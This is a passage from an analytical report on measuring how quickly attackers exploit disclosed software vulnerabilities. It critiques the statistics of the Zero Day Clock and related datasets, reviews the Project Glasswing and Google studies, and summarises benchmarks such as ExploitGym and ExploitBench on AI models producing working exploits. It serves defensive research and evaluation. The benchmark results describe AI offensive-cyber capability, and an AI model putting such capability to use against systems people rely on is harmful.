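Epidemiologists face the same difficulty during an outbreak when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes right truncation from right censoring. An observation is right-censored when the analyst knows that the event came after a certain time but not when. In right-truncated data, the cases with long intervals are missing.

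The Zero Day Clock calls its problem right-censoring, but its data are truncated because it leaves out CVEs with no confirmed exploitation. Suppose an analyst follows all 10,000 vulnerabilities published in a month and finds that attackers exploited 45 of them within 30 days. The analyst knows that the other 9,955 were still unexploited at that point and can report a rate of 0.45%. With truncated data, which would list only the 45, the analyst could not calculate a rate or tell how many slow cases are still to come.

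*Best practices* describes another bias that appears when case numbers change. Recently infected people are overrepresented in the data during a growing epidemic, which makes delays look shorter than they are, and the reverse happens when the epidemic shrinks. The same bias can arise when an analyst groups vulnerabilities by the year they entered a catalogue, as VulnCheck does for its headline median.

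For example, suppose attackers exploit half of the vulnerabilities they target in the year of publication and the other half two years later. If 100 of these vulnerabilities become public every year, each year's listings contain 50 fast cases and 50 slow ones. If the number published then doubles to 200, that year's listings have 100 fast cases but still only 50 slow ones, so the fast share rises from 50% to 67%. It returns to 50% two years later, when the slow attacks on the larger group arrive. This bias probably explains little of the recent fall in VulnCheck's median, because the number of quickly exploited vulnerabilities has hardly grown. It could become important if AI greatly increases the number of exploitable flaws that people publish.

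The mix of software can also change the average. In the redesigned Zero Day Clock, as it stood in September 2026, the number of exploited vulnerabilities that catalogues listed each month had risen from 6.1 to 25.8 for web publishing software and plugins, but only from 6.9 to 7.3 for operating systems. If attackers always took ten days to exploit a plugin and 100 to exploit an operating system, that change alone would cut the combined mean from 58 days to 30.

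### Can truncation produce a negative average?

Some people accept that truncation exists but argue that it can't explain the latest figures. In *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, written for the security-testing company StackHawk, Gerlach (2026) reports that the Zero Day Clock's trimmed mean for 2026 had fallen to −23 hours. Gerlach concedes that a partial year biases the figure downward but argues that this bias can only pull it towards zero: "It cannot manufacture a negative one."

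Truncation cannot make a single interval negative, but it can make an average negative. If attackers exploit five vulnerabilities −10, 0, 5, 100 and 400 days after disclosure, the average is 99 days. On disclosure day, only the first two exploits are visible, and they average −5 days. The average is negative because truncation leaves out the positive values that outweigh the −10.

A negative average can therefore arise even if only some of the recorded attacks came before disclosure, and such attacks are not new. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount that the 18 vulnerabilities Bilge and Dumitraş studied in 2012 had been under attack for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

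A trimmed mean can turn negative even when attackers exploit most vulnerabilities after disclosure, so Gerlach's claim that it cannot is also wrong. The Clock's May audit covered 44 vulnerabilities from 2026, and trimming 5% from each end removes about two cases per end. Suppose attackers exploited 37 of the 44 ten days after disclosure and the other seven 80 days before it. After trimming, 35 cases at +10 and five at −80 remain, and their mean is −1.25 days, even though attackers exploited only 16% of the original group before disclosure.

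Gerlach expects the 2026 figure to change in size as more of the year's data comes in, but not to change sign. However, the May audit put the trimmed mean for 2026 at +2.4 days, so two readings a few months apart have already differed in sign.

### Why means and medians disagree

A few very long intervals can raise the mean far above the median, as they did in Householder and colleagues' data. In the five-vulnerability example, the mean is 99 days and the median is five. If the slowest attack had taken 4,000 days instead of 400, the mean would be 819 days and the median would still be five. Truncation removes the longest intervals first, so it distorts the mean more than the median.

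The median has a different weakness. These datasets combine vulnerabilities exploited almost immediately with others exploited much later, so a small shift in the proportions can change the median greatly. Suppose attackers exploit 48 of one year's 100 vulnerabilities on disclosure day and the other 52 after 60 days. The median is 60 days. If the next year's figures are 52 on disclosure day and 48 after 60 days, the median falls to zero, while the mean falls only from 31.2 days to 28.8.

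The Zero Day Clock's median reached zero for 2025 in this way, and it now contains almost no information about vulnerabilities that attackers exploit after publication. The median would still be zero if attackers took a year to exploit each of them instead of a week.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid this problem by reporting separate medians for exploitation before and after disclosure. They also count cases separately when the two dates are identical or when the order of events is unknown.

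### Disputes over the dates

Even with full follow-up and a suitable average, wrong dates will give a wrong trend. In *Zero Day Clock* on jericho.blog, Brian Martin, who works on Flashpoint's commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, criticizes the project of that name for this problem. He likes the idea but thinks the project's chart mostly shows a skew in the data.

Part of the criticism is about definitions. When Martin looked, the site's front page defined time to exploit as the gap between CVE disclosure and confirmed exploitation, and another page as the gap between public disclosure and the availability of an exploit, so both the start and end dates differed. The site's published rules now use CVE publication and confirmed exploitation, but 19% of the end dates still come from a database of exploit code.

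Rule changes also seem to have altered the results. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives the site's medians as 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024. The May audit gives 68 days, 5.3 days and 12 hours. Both versions cover 3,515 vulnerabilities, so the differences probably come from how the operators processed the dates, not from new attacks.

Martin also objects that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, the first year on the chart. VulnCheck did not exist until 2021. Martin dates CISA's catalogue to October 2022; it actually opened in November 2021, but the objection still holds. If CISA listed a vulnerability from the end of 2018 on the catalogue's opening day, the listing date would give an interval of 1,038 days, even if attackers had exploited the flaw within a week. Sparse early records can therefore create a downward trend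 by making old intervals too long. The operators respond by using exploit-code dates, which avoid relying on a listing date that may be too late but mark a different event from exploitation.

The third objection is that a CVE record can appear well after a vulnerability becomes public. Martin's extreme example is CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. Short delays can also change the result. In the file-sharing example from the first section, the vendor disclosed the flaw on 5 March and criminals attacked on 12 March, an interval of seven days. If the CVE record had appeared on 19 March, the Clock would have recorded −7 days and classified the flaw as a zero-day.

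The site lists this delay among its limitations, but a CVE record that is only a few weeks late passes its −180-day filter. Martin reports that the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89, even though VulnDB's list of exploited vulnerabilities is larger than VulnCheck's (6,810 to 4,621). Late CVE records would explain such a gap. But VulnDB is a commercial product that outsiders can't easily check, and Martin helps run it. Late records could also explain a high share of zero-days in every year, but they could explain a rising share only if the delays were getting longer or more common.

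Delays in noticing attacks also affect measured intervals. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) measured these delays in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, using about 300 rented cloud servers at a time. Each server accepted connections for around ten minutes before a new one replaced it at a different address. Between March 2021 and March 2023, the servers recorded attempts to exploit 63 vulnerabilities. In half of the cases they compared with CISA's catalogue, the researchers' servers had recorded exploitation more than 30 days before CISA listed the vulnerability. Some of that delay reflects the catalogue's late start, because the study began eight months before the catalogue opened.

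A fixed window doesn't solve this problem, because an attack on day five that CISA lists on day 40 falls outside a 30-day count based on listing dates.

Sensors such as decoy servers give better dates but miss many attacks. The Zero Day Clock notes that the decoy servers behind one of its charts have detected exploitation of only a quarter of the vulnerabilities in its combined catalogue. They have detected it for 45% of those in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems, and none of those in Apple's products. If operators add more of these servers each year, they will also tend to catch the first attack sooner.

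### What the Luxembourg study found

The Zero Day Clock's operators had an AI agent audit their figures. The agent confirmed that the calculations gave the expected results but did not test whether the dates were right. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's November 2026 study for the Luxembourg response centre, CIRCL, shows how much wrong dates can change results, even when the arithmetic is correct.

The software Vulnerability-Lookup gathers dated statements about each vulnerability from CVE records, vendors' advisories, KEV catalogues and reports of attacks. For each event, such as the first attack or the first patch, it keeps the earliest statement and a link to the source. An accurate statement can't be older than the event it describes, so the earliest one gives the closest upper limit on the true date. Many sources give only the day, so if an attack and a patch have the same date, the software treats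 their order as unknown instead of recording an interval of zero.

The first run, on 28 October, produced exploitation dates for 5,620 vulnerabilities. The source links revealed the error described earlier, that 2,225 of these dates (40%) were when exploit code was published in Exploit-DB, a public archive. Correcting this left 3,574 vulnerabilities. Among those with a patch dated after exploitation, the median wait for the patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Someone who saw only the two medians might have thought vendors had started patching almost four times as fast.

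The Previdian catalogue had filled in 375 of its listing dates with the exact second at which the CVE record appeared. When the researchers read these as real listing dates, 157 vulnerabilities seemed to have been exploited before disclosure, most of them by a fraction of a second. Excluding those dates reduced the number to 69. In other cases, a vendor had added a new vulnerability to an old advisory, so the software took the advisory's original date as the date of disclosure. An advisory from 2024 made one 2026 vulnerability appear to have waited 744 days for a patch, when the correct figure was 21 days.

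Of the 3,758 vulnerabilities in the final data, 1,041 have exploitation dates that fall on days when a catalogue listed, or the researchers' system imported, a large batch. CISA listed 287 vulnerabilities on its catalogue's first day, and an import of older records from the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers, added 324 on one day in October 2023. Attackers had exploited these vulnerabilities earlier, often years earlier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such dates from their intervals, but the Zero Day Clock's five published filters include no similar rule.

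Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mainly wanted to know how long attacks run before a patch exists. They had patch evidence for only 590 vulnerabilities, the 15.7% mentioned earlier. They excluded 135 because of batch dates and 89 because they could not tell which event came first. The patch evidence came before the exploitation evidence for 307 of the remaining 366. For the other 59, it came after, by a median of 7.6 days.

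Even this figure is hard to interpret. For 50 of the 59 vulnerabilities, the exploitation date is the date a catalogue listed the vulnerability, so the attack probably began earlier. For 42 of them, the patch date comes from Red Hat, which packages software written by others, so the original developers may have released a fix earlier. The first error shortens the interval and the second lengthens it, and the researchers could not determine which was larger.

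A language model classified the Telegram posts that supply 343 of the study's exploitation dates, and nobody has measured how often it was right. The study also doesn't break its intervals down by year, so it can't establish whether attackers have become faster. But its results do show that errors in the records can be as large as the changes people attribute to attackers.

### What a sound timing study should report

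Epidemiologists have worked on these problems for longer and still often get them wrong. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that researchers rarely dealt correctly with censoring, truncation and changing case numbers, and that the resulting errors were large enough to affect later work. It offers a checklist for reporting delays. A similar list for exploit timing would start with the exact events that mark the start and end of the interval, the date on which the data end, and the number of vulnerabilities in each cohort, including those that attackers have not exploited.

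The redesigned Zero Day Clock has adopted some good practices. Its chart of attack rates by severity follows every cohort for the same 90 days, and its running totals compare an unfinished year only with the same point in earlier years. It also warns that a listing date is not when exploitation began. Better source data would help more. Martin and the CIRCL researchers independently recommend that catalogues publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the listing date. Martin points out that CISA must already know a more accurate date for some of its entries.

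With such dates, a useful result could be quite short. In an invented example, vendors and researchers published 5,000 vulnerabilities in April 2026, and by 31 October there was evidence of attacks on 40 of them. Attackers had exploited 12 before disclosure, eight in the first week after it, six more by day 30 and five more by day 90. For the other nine, the only date was a catalogue listing. Counting the first week separately would show a shift within the first month that a 30-day total would miss.

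To find out whether attackers had sped up, the analyst would compare these numbers with those for April 2025 as the catalogue showed them on 31 October 2025. Using today's figures for the 2025 cohort could hide a real acceleration, because evidence of early attacks would have had an extra year to emerge. Analysts can make the fair comparison only if somebody has kept dated copies of the catalogue.

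## Whether AI caused the change in the field data

A fall in the time to exploit would not show what caused it, even if it were measured perfectly. Most of the reported fall came too early for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to have caused it. In the Zero Day Clock's data, the median time dropped from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021 and about five for 2023. For a vulnerability published on the last day of 2021, the 68 days ended in March 2022, more than eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

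*Certifying Ghosts* concedes that most of the decline from 2018 to 2023 came before general-purpose hacking agents were operational. One of the earliest results on its timeline of such agents is from April 2024, when researchers reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given a description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions.

The paper argues that the early decline strengthens its case against European security certificates, because defenders were already running out of time and agents will take away what time they have left. This prediction about agents may prove right, but the yearly medians don't demonstrate it.

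AI could have played a role since 2024, even though the interval was already shrinking before 2023. Whatever shortened it then may still be at work, so the interval might have kept shrinking even if nobody had built a capable agent. To detect an effect of AI, an analyst would need to find a steeper fall than the earlier trend predicts. The Zero Day Clock's median can't show such a fall because it had already reached zero for 2025.

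### What else was changing

Wider cataloguing probably explains a good part of the early decline. *Certifying Ghosts* repeats its analysis with the European Union's vulnerability database and finds that the median time from publication to listing fell from 202 days for 2021 to 24 for 2022 and five for 2023. The paper treats these years as free of the distortion that comes from adding old vulnerabilities to a new catalogue. However, of the 1,632 European records it uses, 1,628 also appear in CISA's catalogue, which opened in November 2021. That opening date inflated the intervals of most vulnerabilities from 2021 but none from 2022, so it, rather than faster attacks, may explain much of the drop from 202 days to 24.

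Better detection could have a similar effect. Mosk took vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026, tracked them until late October 2026, and compared the products of different groups of firms. The Glasswing firms in the table are the large US companies that later received Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model.

| | Glasswing firms | 26 other large non-Chinese firms | Chinese firms | All other firms |
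|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerabilities with known exploitation | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Of these, exploited by publication day | 57% | 44% | 25% | 41% |
| Median days from publication to first evidence | 0 | 6 | 175 | 17 |
| Of these, listed by CISA | 72% | 52% | 6% | 16% |

Attackers eventually exploited about the same share of vulnerabilities in Chinese products as in most others, but the first evidence of exploitation took a median of 175 days to appear. Mosk concludes that people notice these attacks later. Many of the flaws are in home routers and cameras, which few security teams watch. The attacks may also have started later, and the dates alone can't distinguish late attacks from late detection. If late detection caused most of the delay, better monitoring could shorten the measured interval by months without any change in what attackers do.

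Another possible cause is a change in which products attackers target, which can be checked against the same table. The Clock's share of vulnerabilities exploited by publication day rose by 35 percentage points between 2018 and 2025. A complete switch from Chinese products to those of the Glasswing firms would have raised the share in Mosk's data by 32 points. No switch that large took place, so a change of vendors cannot explain the whole rise, though a finer division by type of product might explain more.

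The targets of exploitation have changed. IT Pro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026) reports that 43 of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025 affected products made for businesses, a record, while attacks through web browsers fell to a historical low. AI products have also become targets. They accounted for almost 6% of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). AI can therefore change the exploitation figures even if it doesn't help attackers.

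The attackers also changed. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google identified who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked in 2025, and linked 18 of those 42 to companies that sell surveillance tools. A company that sells access to phones has a reason to find flaws and use them before anyone publishes them. If such companies account for a larger share of known attacks, the average interval falls even if no one has become quicker at exploiting published flaws.

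A general increase in zero-day attacks would also lower the average, but this explanation fits the period before 2023 better than the period since. The zero-day share of Mandiant's data rose until 2023. Google's yearly count of zero-days then fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, before rising to 90 in 2025. Those figures show no surge during the years when AI agents became useful.

The remaining possible explanation is public exploit code, which lets attackers copy other people's work. Mosk's sources list exploit code for 16,801 vulnerabilities and known attacks for only 5,718, so attackers have far more published code than they seem to use. This explanation also overlaps with AI. If researchers use AI to write and publish exploits sooner, and criminals copy them, then AI has sped up the attacks even though the criminals did not use it themselves.

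Several of these changes happened in the same years, so yearly averages can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires comparing vulnerabilities or firms that AI affected with ones it did not.

### Google's before-and-after comparison

On 30 September 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group published an analysis that credits AI with a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence on discovery is strong. Greig reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. There were also 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

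Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of about 70%. The article's subheading gives almost 100%, which doesn't match these figures. Zero-days, by Google's patch-based definition, rose from eight a month to 11. The other vulnerabilities, which attackers first exploited after a patch, rose from two or three a month to about seven. More than half of the growth therefore came from flaws that vendors had already fixed.

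One would expect this if AI were helping attackers work backwards from patches. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so somebody who compares the old and new versions can learn where the flaw was. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to automate this comparison with AI than to look for new zero-days. But they say only that "it is possible", which is much more cautious than their headline finding.

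In their main example, an AI agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to manage remote access. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. But again, nothing in Greig's account shows that the attackers used AI. An analyst could find plenty of cases from before 2023 in which attackers exploited a flaw within four days of disclosure.

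The comparison between 2025 and 2026 also has no control group of vulnerabilities or firms that AI did not affect. Disclosures doubled during 2026, and having more published flaws to choose from could alone have led attackers to exploit more of them, even if they worked exactly as before. AI might still have caused the increase indirectly, by helping researchers find and publish more flaws. The reported figures count the vulnerabilities attackers exploited each month, not how soon after disclosure the attacks began, so a rise from 10.5 to 18 is compatible with faster attacks, slower attacks or no change in speed.

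Two other datasets do not show the same growth. VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication stayed near 200 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 (2026) reports that disclosures of severe vulnerabilities doubled from 4,268 in the second quarter of 2025 to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed near 40. Both datasets stop in June and Google's runs through August, so the difference may reflect an increase in attacks over the summer. CyberScoop notes that the big AI bug-hunting programs had barely started by June. Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced theirs in May. Microsoft's monthly security update grew from 206 vulnerabilities in June to 622 in July. But Google's data are much smaller than VulnCheck's and concentrate on attacks its own analysts track, which could explain the difference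 equally well.

Google also found that the flaws AI discovers tend to be more dangerous than those people discover. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that about half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's machine. Disclosures that Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they were still only 3% of the total. Attackers have not made heavy use of such flaws so far, although one would expect them to. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity says that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first.

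### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Unlike Google's analysis, Mosk's study of Project Glasswing includes a group of firms that could not get the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 and named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source programs, and many had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations but did not publish their names.

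Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any stage. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies whose majority owners are based there. Mosk therefore uses 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many router makers, as the main comparison group. A second group has 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet. Some of them may have received the model in June, so comparisons with them stop at the end of May.

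The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Glasswing firms go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while comparison firms go from six to nine. Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled, but some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since comparison firms' disclosures rose by 50%. Dividing three by 1.5 gives an estimate that access doubled disclosures. This works only if the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the project. The groups don't need to be the same size or follow the same disclosure rules.

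Mosk applies the idea to monthly data from October 2025 to September 2026 with the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is a firm's number of disclosures in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes anything that changed for all of them at once. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month.

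Several checks support this result. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access. When Mosk pretended that the project had started a year earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero. Leaving out any one of the Glasswing firms changed the estimate only modestly. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing a backlog of old reports. The firms' own teams found 32 vulnerabilities a month per firm, up from about four.

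The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of the 26 large non-Chinese firms, though that comparison covers just the first two months after the launch. Chinese firms also lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. "More than doubled" therefore describes the increase relative to the Chinese firms, and perhaps half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, may come from other differences in the two groups' access to AI.

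The project also affected firms outside it. Independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to vendors, and they now had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own AI-assisted teams. Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. This shift raises disclosures in the comparison groups and could make the effect of access look smaller than it was.

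### Dilution and the number of attacks

Publishing more vulnerabilities could have given attackers more to exploit. To test this, Mosk took the earliest known exploitation date from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues and counted attacks within fixed windows of one, two or three months after publication.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a fall of 1.8, which is more than the original 1.4%. Over three months, the fall was not statistically significant. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the fall was significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", which seems right with only 13 firms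 in the project.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 380 vulnerabilities a month in total. If attackers exploit 6.5 of them, the share is 1.7%. If the firms then disclose 760 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.9%. Mosk calls this dilution and thinks it explains the result, because the number of vulnerabilities exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

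Dilution especially affects the zero-day share. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody has caught an attack, whereas a model that scans code finds flaws that attackers may not be using, so adding thousands of these flaws will lower the share almost automatically. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall too. It hasn't fallen detectably so far, but before the project began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

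The counts are also very imprecise. The next table converts Mosk's estimates, which compare the Glasswing firms with the large non-Chinese firms, into percentage changes with approximate 95% intervals.

| Number of Glasswing vulnerabilities | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
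| Exploited by publication day | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| First exploited after publication, within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |
| With public exploit code within three months | +65% | −2% to +178% |

Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, which is true for attacks within three months but not for those within one month, where the uncertainty interval extends to an increase of 164%. The counts also don't rule out a doubling of attacks that began after publication, which matter most for the time to exploit. Those attacks may have nearly tripled or fallen by three quarters. Only five of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from the launch period were first exploited after disclosure and within 90 days, so Mosk could not estimate whether the time from disclosure to exploitation had changed.

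Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code did not change, so the number with exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in proportion to disclosures. Compared with the Chinese firms, that number rose less than disclosures did. Researchers apparently kept writing demonstration exploits for the new vulnerabilities, while the number of known attacks stayed about the same.

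Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws they expect to bring the best return. If so, a criminal group that can run three campaigns a month will still run three when it has twice as many exploits to choose from. This weakens the idea that public exploit code has been driving attacks, at least over a few months.

The extra flaws were apparently not trivial. High-impact vulnerabilities rose more than the total, to about two and a half times their earlier number relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk also found no change in the average score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. But early scores depend heavily on the type of flaw, so they partly measure how dangerous a vulnerability looks.

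The study does not cover some risks. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Most of the vulnerabilities the model found were therefore still unpublished, and some were presumably unpatched. Mosk also has no data on whether customers installed vendors' patches.

### The comparison that is missing

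The main limitation is that the defenders had the model and the attackers did not. The finding that attacks didn't increase is good news about disclosure, but it isn't evidence that AI gives attackers no uplift.

The method would also miss most of the help that attackers get from other models. Suppose criminals began using a public model in April 2026 and became twice as fast at exploiting everyone's software. Attacks within a month of publication would rise for the Glasswing firms, the Chinese firms and everyone else. The month effect in Mosk's equation would absorb this rise, and the estimated effect of Glasswing could still be zero.

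To estimate how much AI helps attackers, researchers need to compare attackers with and without access to it. One approach is to find out when known criminal groups each began using a strong model, then compare how quickly they exploited newly disclosed vulnerabilities before and after that date. Groups that had not yet adopted a model would serve as the comparison. Investigators might get the adoption dates from seized messages or from AI companies' records of misuse. The weakness is that groups choose when to adopt AI, and the most ambitious ones may adopt it early while also getting faster for other reasons, such as hiring better people.

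A change that the groups did not choose would be more convincing evidence. If an AI company closes one group's accounts and the group's attacks slow down while similar groups' attacks do not, the model was probably helping. The group could switch to another company's model, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Another approach starts from the release of a strong open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Attackers everywhere get it on the same day, so the comparison has to be between vulnerabilities that the model helps to exploit and vulnerabilities that it doesn't. The second kind is hard to find. One could compare memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, with other flaws, because a crash confirms that a memory-safety flaw is real and so lets an AI test its guesses easily. But when the Glasswing firms got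 Mythos Preview, their disclosures of other flaws rose at least as much. If the model also affects the comparison group, the comparison would understate the model's effect.

Such a study would also need a very large sample. For firms outside Mosk's three named groups, attackers first exploited about 0.4% of vulnerabilities in the 90 days after publication. If AI raised this to 0.6% for one kind of flaw, a difference-in-differences study would need about 35,000 vulnerabilities in each of its four groups (both kinds of flaw, before and after the release) to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about 140,000 in total, and the 34 months that Mosk studied had only 176,384 published CVEs. A study using timing data would need fewer cases, but only if catalogues recorded the day of the first observed attack.

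## Laboratory tests of capability, speed and cost

In a laboratory, researchers can give two models the same vulnerable program, the same instructions and the same time limit. They can then see whether each model succeeds, how long it takes and how much it costs.

Early tests mostly reported whether a model could exploit a vulnerability. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published vulnerabilities, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Recent tests are larger and harder, and many also record time and cost.

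### Two results from one set of runs

Suppose a researcher gives two models the same ten vulnerabilities and up to six hours for each. The table shows how many each model has exploited after different amounts of time.

| Time per vulnerability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 6 |
| 6 hours | 4 | 8 |

Each row gives a success rate at a fixed time limit. Both models succeed 40% of the time with one hour, but model B succeeds twice as often as model A with six hours. Each column gives the time needed to reach a fixed success rate. Model A reaches 30% within half an hour, sooner than model B, but model B reaches 60% within two hours and model A never does.

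Let S(b) be the share of tasks a model completes within a time budget b. The usual capability score is S(b) for one chosen b. The time needed to reach a success rate p is the smallest b for which S(b) is at least p. The budget can also be measured in dollars or in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

A run that reaches the limit without success stays in the data as a right-censored observation, whereas most exploit-timing datasets omit unexploited vulnerabilities.

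A test's time limit affects whether a result looks like a new capability or just greater speed. If an old model fails after two hours and a new one succeeds, the old model might have succeeded after 20 hours, in which case the new one is only faster. Researchers can check this by giving the old model more time.

### Exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested two Anthropic models. The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must produce an exploit that runs code without permission.

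In the main experiment, each model had one attempt, lasting up to two hours, to exploit each vulnerability with standard defences switched off. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and none of the other four models exploited more than 15.

The researchers then extended the limit to six hours for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes after half an hour and gained almost none in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. The difference between them is therefore not mainly one of speed, at least within six hours. This is some of the clearest evidence that Mythos Preview had a capability that earlier AI systems lacked.

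The score depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues accepted an exploit only if it used the assigned vulnerability. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets and GPT-5.5 into 210, but often through a flaw other than the assigned one. The stricter rule makes models easier to compare, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw had worked.

When the researchers switched on defences and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

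### Partial and complete exploits

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a smaller set of 41 vulnerabilities, all in the browser engine V8, and kept the engine's normal defences on. It gave each model the patch as well as a description of the flaw. It checked 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. None of the eight publicly available models produced any in the main experiment, though GPT-5.5 produced one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. The public models' failures did not cluster at the turn limit, so Lee and Brumley think weak reasoning explains them better than a lack of time, which is consistent with the six-hour experiment.

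The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reports the share of ExploitBench's milestones that a model reaches. Mosk quotes CAISI's scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gives scores of 32% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

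These percentages can make models look closer in capability than they are. Kimi K3's 32% is more than half of Mythos Preview's score, but Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits, while the most capable models in the same assessment averaged 20 out of 41. Partial scores are still useful because they can show progress toward a complete exploit that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

### Expert exercises and simulated networks

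The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 short exercises at four levels of difficulty. In each one, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate at the expert level, averaged over five runs per exercise. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens.

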